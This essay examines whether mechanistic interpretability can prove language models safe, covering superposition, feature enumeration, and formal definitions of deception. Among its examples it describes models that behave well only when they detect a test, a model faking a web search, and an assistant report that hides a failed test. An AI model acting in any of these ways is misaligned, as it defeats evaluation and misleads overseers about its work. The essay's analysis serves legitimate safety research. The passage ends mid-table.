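# Provable and enumerative safety guarantees from mechanistic interpretability

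## What a guarantee about a neural network would say

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network turns its input into its output, and aims to describe that computation as steps a person can follow. Engineers design the training process, but training produces the network's inner workings, and in almost all cases nobody knows what they are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal.

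Developers who test a language model learn only how it behaved on those tests. If they could predict its behaviour on any input, they might be able to guarantee, for instance, that it never gives out a recipe for a nerve agent or never deliberately deceives its user. Sharkey and colleagues judged in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability still needed considerable progress to meet most of its goals.

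### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation that uses many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and after that they stay fixed. The calculation runs in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies and adds them using its weights, and usually applies a simple non-linear operation, such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they change with every input. A neuron is one position in the list a layer produces after its non-linear step. Since a list of d numbers can be treated as an arrow in d-dimensional space, researchers talk about "directions" in the activations.

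Most current language models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every possible next token a score, called a logit. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps for a very small transformer. The network looks up a vector for each token in a table and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. This gives a running total at each position, called the residual stream. An attention head then computes how strongly each position draws on the positions before it, turns those strengths into proportions that sum to one, and adds a transformed mixture of the earlier vectors to the stream. A final table converts the stream at the last position into logits. Large models stack many such layers and alternate them with blocks of ordinary neurons, called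 MLP layers.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Most neurons don't stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties that the network represents internally. They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, which may involve many neurons. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

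The term "feature" is loosely defined. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and does not commit to any of them. Any guarantee that begins "for every feature" is therefore imprecise too.

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more than d features if it lets their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, where one active feature looks like a slight activation of others. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. One network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When all five were equally important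 and each was active on only 5% of inputs, it kept all five and arranged their directions in a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. Projecting the activation vector onto a feature's direction gives a reading of how active that feature is. If only feature 1 is active, and fully so, its reading is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and those for the two features on the far side are cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A small negative constant reduces the 0.31, and the network rescales its weights to compensate, which is why the learned points sit slightly off the unit circle. Five features can therefore fit in two dimensions with little error, as long as only one is active at a time.

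Now suppose features 1 and 3 are active together. Each reading drops to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Feature 2, which lies between them and is absent from the input, reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The strongest reading belongs to something that isn't there. If the features occur independently, two or more of them coincide on only about 2.3% of inputs, so the network can afford the error on average. Somebody trying to prove a statement about every input cannot. (Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toys to real networks.)

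To recover feature directions from a real network, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the first one's activations. It rewrites each activation vector x as

x ≈ b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b₀ is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(x) is how active that direction is on this input, never less than zero. Training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction and also the sum of the fᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero, so that each x becomes a sum of a few entries from a long list. That list is the feature dictionary. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors, and learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries. Whatever the sum fails to reproduce is the unexplained remainder, and coverage is the share that the explanation does account for. The entries are candidates.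 Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic about whether a network is really composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63, and found a simple circuit. The single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer and copies whatever it attends to into the output, so the model nearly always outputs the largest number. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation like this matches what the network computes.

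### Four forms of claim

"The model is safe" is not something anyone could prove. Someone first has to say which outputs count as bad, and over which inputs. The candidates for a guarantee then come in four forms, and the letters stand for them from here on:

- (a) No input in a stated set X gives a bad output.
- (b) Average performance over a distribution D of inputs is at least b.
- (c) The probability of a bad output over D is at most ε.
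- (d) No mechanism of kind K influences the output.

Claim (a) covers every input in X, however rarely it turns up in practice. It needs some care for language models, which normally pick each token at random, with probabilities determined by the logits. Those probabilities are never exactly zero, so almost any output is technically possible on any input. This matters in practice too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that prompts a model refuses on most attempts can sometimes produce useful instructions under repeated sampling. A workable version of (a) either assumes the model always picks the top-scoring token or states that no input in X raises the probability of a bad output above some threshold.

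Gross and colleagues use claim (b) as the template for their theorems, with accuracy as the measure of performance. Because the claim is about an average, a model can meet a high value of b and still fail on exactly the inputs an attacker would pick.

Formally, (c) is a special case of (b) in which an acceptable output scores 1, a bad one scores 0, and b = 1 − ε. It is listed separately because the acceptable failure rates are so different. An accuracy of 95% may be respectable, but nobody would accept a 5% rate of catastrophe. In Jones and colleagues' setup, a developer wants to know the chance that at least one of n uses goes wrong. If each use fails with probability at most ε, that chance is at most nε. Keeping this bound to 1% across a billion uses requires an ε of one in a hundred billion.

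Claim (d) concerns causes. Outputs alone can't show that a model never *deliberately* deceives, because a model with no deceptive mechanism can still say false things out of ignorance. Elhage and colleagues hoped to reach such claims by listing every feature, but they expect any model that represents the world to represent deception somewhere. They suggest claiming that deception features play no part in certain circuits, which is weaker than claiming that no such features exist. Anyone who states K must also do so in terms of what is inside the network, which can be strange. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition through a Fourier transform, a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect.

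### How far testing goes

Testing can support a claim of form (c) without any knowledge of the network's internals. Suppose a developer runs n independent tests with inputs drawn from D and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of 3" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that an effect's absence from a trial does not mean the drug is free of it.

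A million clean tests therefore give ε of about 3 in a million. That would be excellent for many products, but it still allows about 3,000 failures over a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in a billion would take 3 billion clean tests. Jones and colleagues put evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in use. A thousand clean tests would still allow 3 million failures per billion queries.

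Tests can still provide useful evidence, and Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* where they stop doing so. The calculation compares two hypotheses, one with a given rate of harmful outputs and one with half that rate. If the given rate is 1%, 458 prompts without a harmful output shift the odds tenfold towards the safer hypothesis. If it is 0.1%, 520 such prompts multiply the odds of the worse hypothesis by 0.77, which is barely any evidence. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a test that finds no harmful outputs cannot even halve those odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000.

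Testers can sample more cleverly. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test prompt is to elicit the bad behaviour, even if the prompt didn't elicit it, and extrapolate from the riskiest ones. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. These forecasts are useful, but they don't bound the risk. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) does give a bound, on the chance that the next session shows a kind of failure no earlier session has shown. The bound stays valid no matter when the tester decides to stop.

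Both methods, like the 3/n rule, rely on tests that resemble real use. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between the two if the tester knows what it is, but often nobody does. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used a detector built on GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. If a model can make the same distinction and behaves well only when it detects a test, it will pass any number of tests.

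They address this by replaying the openings of real conversations and having the new model write the next reply. This removes most of the giveaways, but the replays still don't match live use exactly. For one misbehaviour, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the replay environment and the live one. They also acknowledge that replays can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

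Testing every possible input would prove whether a guarantee holds, and this is feasible for a small enough network. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of 64 because four was the longest length they could feasibly test exhaustively. There are 64⁴ such sequences, or about 16.8 million. A fifth token would raise the count to more than a billion. For a short prompt of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, the count is around 10⁴⁷⁰.

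### What the mechanism could add

A network has no room for a separate rule for each of those prompts. The same weights process all of them, and Sharkey and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as driven by the hypothesis that generalisation arises from shared computation. If that hypothesis is right, one fact about a mechanism can cover a vast number of inputs. In the largest-of-four transformers, two 64-by-64 tables largely determine which numbers the head attends to and what it copies, so one can examine 8,192 table entries instead of 16.8 million sequences. An argument from the tables also holds for sequences nobody has run, provided it bounds what the rest of the network contributes.

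A guarantee based on a network's weights would matter most for rare failures. Suppose a mechanism responds only to one phrase that appears once in a billion conversations. A tester who samples conversations will almost certainly never see it act, but the weights that implement it are always present, so an analyst who examines them has at least a chance of finding it.

The chance of getting such a guarantee depends on whether the network can be broken into understandable parts. Bricken and colleagues note that the volume of possible internal states grows exponentially with the size of the model, and they see no way to search or enumerate that space unless it decomposes into components that people can understand one at a time. The decomposition also has to hold everywhere. Elhage and colleagues argue that useful statements about safety need accounts that are valid over the full range of inputs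 and outside it. This requirement is hard to reconcile with how researchers obtain feature dictionaries, because a sparse autoencoder learns from activations on a sample of text and cannot learn a feature that was never active in that sample.

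## The argument from a complete list of features

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that it might be possible to check every feature of a language model, even though nobody can try every input. They made the proposal in "The Strategic Picture of Superposition", a section of their paper on toy models. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate. They did not know how to show this, but the most promising tool they could think of was the ability to go through all of a network's features. This would allow statements that begin "for every feature", which would be a big step towards showing that certain kinds of circuit are absent. A full list would also include features that nobody had thought to look for, so it might reveal unanticipated dangers.

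An enumerative argument holds that a model is safe because people have listed and checked every feature in it. Chris Olah, one of the paper's co-authors, returned to this argument a year later in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He points out that machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution, whereas "a model will never lie" is a claim about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training. If researchers could solve both superposition and the problem of scale, he writes, a complete set of features "might give one a hook to enumerate over". He calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and sees a significant chance that the research direction as a whole won't work.

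*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) had already drawn a related distinction. A researcher achieves best-case transparency by picking one piece of a network, such as a single attention head, and working out what it does. Worst-case transparency is the ability to answer questions about the whole network, such as whether it contains a certain mechanism anywhere. Unlike best-case questions, these contain a "for all" or a "there is". Best-case work can start with whatever is easiest to understand, but a worst-case answer is only as reliable as the examination of the part that is hardest to understand.

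Hubinger arranges the problems of interpretability in eight levels. Level 1 is understanding individual components, level 4 is answering worst-case questions about a model that isn't trying to evade inspection, and level 7 is answering the same questions about a model that is. A deceptive model could try to evade inspection simply by reasoning deceptively very rarely. Relying on level-4 tools is therefore circular, because it requires already knowing that the model is not deceptive.

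### The premises

Neither Elhage and colleagues nor Olah set the argument out step by step. A reconstruction needs five premises:

1. Everything in the network's activations that affects its behaviour is a sum of features, each with its own direction and strength.
2. The list contains every one of these features.
3. Somebody knows what each feature means, and it means the same thing on every input.
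4. The network can produce the harmful behaviour only by way of features on the list.
5. No feature on the list contributes to the harmful behaviour.

It follows that no input leads to the behaviour. This is a claim of form (a), inferred from a claim of form (d), which is about mechanisms.

If premise 1 is false, part of the computation is in a format that no list of directions covers, so checking the list reveals nothing about that part. If the list is incomplete, the argument covers only the features researchers happened to find, much as testing covers only the cases they happened to run. A list that covers 99.9% of 10 million features still leaves 10,000 unexamined.

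If nobody knows what a feature means, the inspector has counted it but not checked it. If a feature's meaning shifts, a label that fits ordinary text may be wrong on the unusual inputs that the guarantee is supposed to cover. If premise 4 is false, an inspector can correctly clear every entry and the model can still do harm, for instance through a combination of individually harmless features. If premise 5 is false, the inspector has found a dangerous mechanism, so there is no guarantee, but the developer knows what to fix.

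### Deception features in an honest model

Even an honest model will have "deception" features, if only to process novels about con artists, so premise 5 can't be checked simply by looking for such a feature and finding none. In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues therefore replace the claim that there is no such feature with the claim that all the deception features "do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z".

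The correction makes the claim believable but much harder to establish. Someone now has to specify circuits X, Y and Z, which might be the ones that determine what an assistant tells its user about its own actions. Establishing the claim then requires a complete account of those circuits as well as a complete list of features, because a deception feature could exert its influence through any connection that was missed.

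Interference also makes it hard to define "participate", because a component that responds to one feature responds slightly to neighbouring features too. Exactly zero influence is generally unachievable, so the claim needs a stated limit on how much is acceptable.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026; first version 2024) acknowledges this gap. It describes features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, that look relevant to safety, and says a satisfactory analysis would probably have to cover the circuits these features take part in. The features seem plausibly useful for safety, but the paper does not show that any of them is.

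### Why a full list amounts to solving superposition

Elhage and colleagues think that being able to enumerate a network's features is equivalent to solving superposition, so they call any method that can do this a "solution to superposition". If a network has no superposition and gives each feature its own neuron, anyone can list the features by listing the neurons. Some features in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 have their own neurons in this way.

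If a network does have superposition, someone with the full list of feature directions can apply compressed sensing, a set of methods for recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one when most of the long list is zero. This turns each activation vector into the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature.

Compressed sensing works with high probability but not always, and the pentagon network shows how it can fail. Features 1 and 3, both fully active, produce the same vector as feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. No method can distinguish these cases using the activations alone, and a method that looks for the explanation with the fewest active features will choose feature 2 in both cases. Anyone making a universal claim needs a reason to think that such coincidences never happen or never matter.

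The pentagon also shows why nobody can build the list by simple elimination. Without superposition, a researcher could find one feature direction, remove it from the activations and search what was left. This fails for the pentagon because removing one direction squashes the other four onto a single line.

The length of the list is uncertain as well. Elhage and colleagues adapt a bound from compressed sensing. If each of n features is active on a fraction p of inputs, recovering them takes at least about

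n · p · log(1/p)

dimensions, up to an unknown constant. If one ignores the constant and uses natural logarithms, features active on 1% of inputs could number about 22 per dimension. For features active on one input in a million, the figure is about 72,000. They suspect that many features in language models are at least that rare, and give as an example a model's knowledge of people with only a modest public presence, such as themselves. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives a more extreme possibility. Under reasonable assumptions about sparsity, one layer can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, and later layers can still access them easily.

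### Three routes to the list

Researchers could train models without superposition, find the overlapping feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. Elhage and colleagues believed that all three approaches would work on their toy models but looked very difficult for a modern language model.

Superposition is easy to remove from a toy model by penalizing the size of the hidden activations. It seems to appear and disappear at sharp thresholds, which gave Elhage and colleagues some hope that it could be eliminated rather than just reduced. But the penalty also eliminates the less important features, so the model performs worse. A network without superposition may need to be several times larger to perform as well as one with it.

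The size of this disadvantage depends on which resource is scarce. Large models are limited by the amount of arithmetic they need, and only indirectly by their number of neurons. A mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its neurons on each input, so it can have many more of them for the same arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues doubt that superposition would still be worthwhile if a model spent arithmetic only on active neurons. They offer this as a reason to think that competitive models without superposition are possible, but they don't propose a design. Researchers have since trained models to be sparse.

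Finding the directions after training does not affect the model's performance. The result is called an overcomplete basis, a set with more directions than there are dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder tries to learn one. Elhage and colleagues foresaw several difficulties. Anyone searching after training has to decide how many features to look for, whereas the number is clear in a model with one feature per neuron. The features found this way don't correspond to physical parts of the network, so relating them to the weights takes an extra step. They also expected the computation to be huge, with activations for millions of neurons on billions of tokens and a dictionary of perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons. And since training is over, nothing pushes the model towards features that are easier to separate.

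A hybrid approach would train a model to have less superposition and then search for the directions that still overlap. Elhage and colleagues argue that a small reduction in superposition should barely raise the model's error, because training settles near the amount that gives the lowest error, and the error curve is flat at its lowest point. It does not follow that such a small reduction would make the search much easier.

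### The strong feature hypothesis

All of these routes assume that there is a list to find. The usual assumption that features are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) separates a weak form of this hypothesis from a strong one. The weak form is that networks represent many things as directions, and Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considers the evidence for it good. The strong form is that they represent everything this way. Smith uses the term "strong feature hypothesis" for the strong form combined with the claim that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If this hypothesis is true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the entire computation. The enumerative argument depends on it, and examples of the weak form would not establish it,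 however many were found.

Researchers have not always been clear about which form of the linear representation hypothesis they mean. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is a family of hypotheses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that definitions have changed from paper to paper, and recommends that every claim of linear representation specify the model, the location inside it, the feature, and the distribution of inputs evaluated. This is sensible advice, but it also shows how far the evidence is from establishing a premise about every feature on every input.

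Smith particularly doubts that features have fixed meanings. While studying how small language models handle relative clauses, Smith found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But many of these features appeared to have a narrower role when judged by the texts that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset. Researchers often label features from such texts, and here the labels would have missed what the features did in the circuit. Borrowing from Wittgenstein, Smith concludes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which may vary with the context.

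Some features might have a definite use and still be impossible to label by comparing their activity with text. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network contained a similar feature, a researcher could compare that feature's activity with any amount of text and see no pattern. To recognise it as a counter, they would need to understand the procedure it belongs to. The enumerative argument assumes that researchers can identify features first and work out the circuits later.

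### Harm that no feature encodes

A more serious objection concerns premise 4, that harm has to pass through listed features. Smith draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge without storing it explicitly anywhere. AlphaZero, a chess program, is an example. It includes a network that scores positions, and researchers can read some facts about a position's strength from inside that network. But if AlphaZero prefers one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations, the decision appears somewhere in the system, but the reasons for it may not be represented anywhere. Similarly, bacteria behave in ways that promote their own reproduction without representing that goal.

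If a model could deceive tacitly, an inspector could understand every feature and find nothing wrong. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. The chess example shows only that goal-directed behaviour doesn't require an explicit representation of the goal or the reasons. That is enough to undermine a guarantee, but Smith accepts that it is no objection to searching features for examples of worrying behaviour.

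Precursor checking, as Hubinger calls it, is one possible way around the problem. Even if nothing in the network represents deception, deception may require something that is easier to detect. A model that schemes against its training process presumably has to plan some way ahead, so an inspector could try to rule out scheming by showing that the model doesn't plan that far. Hubinger acknowledges that this works only if the precursor is necessary for deception. A model with a short planning horizon might, for example, cooperate with later versions of itself and behave much like one with a long horizon.

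A model can also cause harm because it lacks something. One commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, asks how anyone could detect the absence of a value or concept that a model should have. A medical model with no feature for a dangerous drug interaction could cause harm even if every feature it has is harmless. A complete list of its features would reveal the gap only to someone who already knew what should be there. This is a bigger problem for claims about harm in general than for claims about deliberate deception.

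### Six items or nine

Even if a network's activations consist of features, more than one list of features may fit them. Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes using three colour features and three shape features. A sparse autoencoder with enough entries could instead learn nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape. The Apollo Research essay explains why, using two colours and two shapes. A red square takes two active entries if colour and shape are separate, but only one if "red square" has its own entry, and training favours fewer active entries.

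The training penalty on the sum of the strengths has the same effect. If "red" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, separate entries incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single combined entry of unit length produces the same vector with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41. According to the essay, adjusting the penalty probably would not solve the problem.

Both lists reconstruct the activations perfectly, so reconstruction error can't show which one the network uses. The lists differ on new inputs. If the training sample contained no green triangles, the list of combinations would have eight entries and none would fit a green triangle, but a network with separate colour and shape features could still process one easily. If the attributes were types of request and types of user, the missing combination might be the dangerous one. Adding entries doesn't solve this. Smith notes that, in the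 limit, a dictionary could have one entry for every data point, which would reproduce the data without explaining it.

The Apollo Research essay treats this as one case of a general problem. Features of the activations, meaning patterns that help describe them, can differ from features of the model, meaning those its own computations use. In the essay's example, ten neurons together approximate x², and later layers use only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of those neurons' activations. The other nine dimensions are a by-product of the calculation, but the activations alone don't show this, because the information is in the outgoing weights.

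In a larger version, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions. Each function uses ten neurons, so the average neuron serves twenty functions. A dictionary learned from these activations could be full of by-products that look meaningful, since each would tend to be active on text related to some function. This weakens the claim that deception features play no part in a certain circuit, because the directions in the dictionary might not be the ones the circuit uses.

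Every remedy suggested in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* adds information about how the network uses its activations. Researchers can learn features from several layers at once and penalise the number of connections between them, or they can try to break the weights into circuits. A reader objected in the comments that one could in principle detect the split between colour and shape from the activations alone. The reply was that detecting a structure doesn't show that the model uses it, with the concession that the essay's case is not conclusive.

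### Order among the features

Olah took it for granted that the list would be enormous, and hoped that it would be organised. Features in vision networks often form families whose members differ in one variable, such as orientation, and the connections between them vary in the same regular way. Some language models contain neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language, which suggests a family with two variables. People can understand a large database without reading every row, and an inspector might likewise be able to check a family at a time. (Olah would prefer people to do this work, because it is unclear how far to trust an AI system that audits other AI systems.)

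The nine coloured shapes are a small family of this kind, and arranging them in a grid recovers the original six attributes. But an inspector would still have to examine the weights to learn whether the network uses the grid. A guarantee also requires the family to have no exceptions, and an inspector who checks a few members and infers the rest is relying on sampling again. Most of Olah's examples come from vision models, because superposition has made such structure harder to find in language models.

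Opinion has since shifted towards the critics. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that its title should have said that the hypothesis *is* wrong. Smith added that the field had largely moved on to treating feature dictionaries as tools for exploration. Smith still regards one version as more defensible, though doubtful. In that version, directions are the network's basic units but need not mean anything to a person.

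Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, support something like this version. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K features from a list of M, and that the feature directions overlap little enough for the features to be recoverable. They prove that the list is then unique in a fairly strong sense. No other list can describe every vector with fewer than K active features, and any list shorter than M needs at least 2K for some vectors.

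The proof depends on a condition called richness: every combination of K features has to occur, and their strengths have to vary freely enough that the values don't all lie in a few lower-dimensional slices. The coloured shapes don't meet this condition, because nothing in the example is both red and blue, and "red" and "square" always appear in the same proportion. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the nine-item list. Peng and colleagues also note that they haven't proved that such basic features exist, and that a sceptic could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumption behind it.

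They did, however, derive testable predictions. If basic features exist, larger sparse autoencoders should recover more of them, starting with the most common in the training data. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which convert a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older statistical method, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.

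They also found that some broad features became harder to find as the dictionary grew and then returned at still larger sizes, as their theory predicts. This much agreement would be hard to explain if dictionary entries were arbitrary. But the results are limited to two embedding models, and about 30% of the features in those smaller dictionaries did not persist.

The predicted order of recovery is a problem for the enumerative argument. Common features come first, so the rare ones that testing is most likely to miss would be among the last recovered.

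## What "does not deceive" would have to mean inside a network

Before anyone can check that no feature contributes to deception, they have to define deception. "This model does not deceive" could mean at least three things, each harder than the last to express in terms of a network's internals.

A *truthful* model says nothing false. Checking this requires facts about the world as well as the network. An analyst who understood the network perfectly could predict everything the model would say about a drug's side effects and still not know whether it was true. Statements about the model's own input, such as a test log, are easier to check because the analyst has the log too. Some deceptive statements are not yet true or false, such as promises a model does not intend to keep, which *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) includes in its taxonomy of deception by language models.

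A *sincere* model says nothing contrary to what it internally represents as true. The analyst no longer needs facts about the world, but has to find the model's beliefs. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call a violation a knowing falsehood. Let C be everything that comes before the model's final response, including its written reasoning. The response contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts some statement s for which

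Bel(¬s | C)

holds, meaning that the model, given C, believes s to be false. This definition ignores intent and leaves out misleading truths. It also allows a knowing falsehood to be true. If a model wrongly believes that a test failed and reports that it passed, the report is insincere even though it is correct. A proof that a model is truthful would therefore not show that it is sincere, or the reverse.

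A *non-deceptive* model never acts in order to create a false belief. To check this, an analyst needs to know the model's aims and how it represents the listener, as well as what it believes. This definition also covers silence. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) discusses a definition under which an agent can deceive by withholding information, and under which it is enough that the listener keeps believing something false.

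### A definition in symbols

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses the definition of deception from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli). The definition applies to structural causal games, which are diagrams of chance events, agents' decisions and their payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what. A setting e fixes every chance event. Together, e and the agents' policies determine everything that happens.

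Write Dᵢ(e) for agent i's decision in setting e. In slightly simplified notation, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *From Imitation to Introspection*, say that agent i believes a proposition φ if

Dᵢ(e) = Dᵢ(e | φ) ≠ Dᵢ(e | ¬φ)

The agent acts as it would have if it had observed that φ was true, and it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ was false. A sender S then deceives a target T about φ in setting e when three conditions hold:

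1. S intentionally causes T's decision, D_T(e).
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The first condition needs a definition of its own, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, supply a full one. Their idea is that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose the agent follows policy π and its total payoff is U. It intentionally causes outcome O in setting e if there are

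- a set of variables Y that includes O,
- a set of settings W_V for each variable V in Y, with e in W_O, and
- an alternative policy π′, from a stated reference set, such that

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, Y = Y_π on W]

The right-hand side is the expected payoff of π′ if every variable in Y, within its own settings, took the value it has under π. Finally, no smaller Y or W can satisfy the inequality, which excludes side effects.

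Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition of deception with a war game. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target sees only whether the sender defends or retreats, and wants to attack only a weak sender. In equilibrium, the sender always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

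Always defending earns the sender 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 points on average. The honest policy of retreating when weak earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because a weak sender who retreats gets attacked. But if the target were certain to hold off even when the sender was weak, the honest policy would earn 3. Since 2.9 ≤ 3, the sender intends the target to hold off. The target acts as it would towards a sender it knew to be strong, so it believes the sender is strong, which is false when the sender is weak.

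Condition 3 also holds, because the definition infers beliefs from actions. The sender is a perfect bluffer that defends whether it is strong or weak, so by this definition it has no belief about its own strength. But someone looking inside the sender might well find its actual strength represented there.

Sahbane and colleagues wrote an algorithm that checks for deception by going through every setting of the game. It gives the right answer every time in their two toy games, but they expect it might become intractable in larger ones. Exhaustive testing of a language model fails for the same reason.

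### Which of these terms a network contains

Some terms translate easily. The setting includes the text the model receives and the random numbers used in sampling. The policy is the network together with its sampling rule. The truth of φ and the target's actual belief are outside the network. The terms still to be translated are the sender's beliefs, its payoff and its picture of the target.

Belief has the best-supported counterpart inside a network. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) cites work that recovers latent knowledge from activations, and work on truth-sensitive representations that change a model's output when researchers alter them. But often tracking truth is not enough to make a representation the belief, Bel, in the definition of a knowing falsehood. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence for a belief, none of which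 identifies a location in the network: the context clearly supports it, the model states it once a pressure to deny it is gone, or the model could not have done well on its training data without it.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity, but telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, Gemini was sincere when it falsely claimed to be Qwen.

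Sometimes a model has no belief to find. Shkolnikov told two models to choose one of ten options secretly and to reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the internal state was too, and no run could have contained a particular choice that another lacked. When asked later, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. When the text instead stated the secret choice, they put about 99.9% of their answer probability on it. An analyst could not check the later answers in the first set of runs against a secret choice, because those runs contained none.

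Payoffs are harder still, because developers know what they rewarded in training but the network may not represent that reward. Smith and colleagues compare "reduce training loss" to "maximise inclusive fitness", which explains why an animal exists but is not something the animal thinks about. Researchers can at least assume that an animal feels hunger and fear, and then infer its beliefs from its behaviour, whereas a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain.

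Ward and colleagues' second definition of intention avoids payoffs. It holds that an agent intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour once that outcome is guaranteed. They instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", and it stopped hinting once the user had said the word. But the test can give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make C-4. More likely, it refused because the extra sentence made the danger obvious.

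Chen and colleagues report that language models have internal representations of belief, intention and deception. But finding the concept of intention in a model's activations would not show what the model itself intends, or whether it intends anything.

### A play, an error and a failed test

Suppose a user asks a model for three things. The first is dialogue for a play, and the model writes lines in which a crooked banker tells a widow that her savings are safe. The second is the year a treaty was signed, and the model gives the wrong year because it learned it from a mistaken source. The third is a new feature for a program. The model writes the code, runs the tests, sees one fail, and reports, "I've added the feature and run the test suite." The report is true, but the user concludes from it that the tests passed.

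| | Truthful? | Sincere? | Non-deceptive? |
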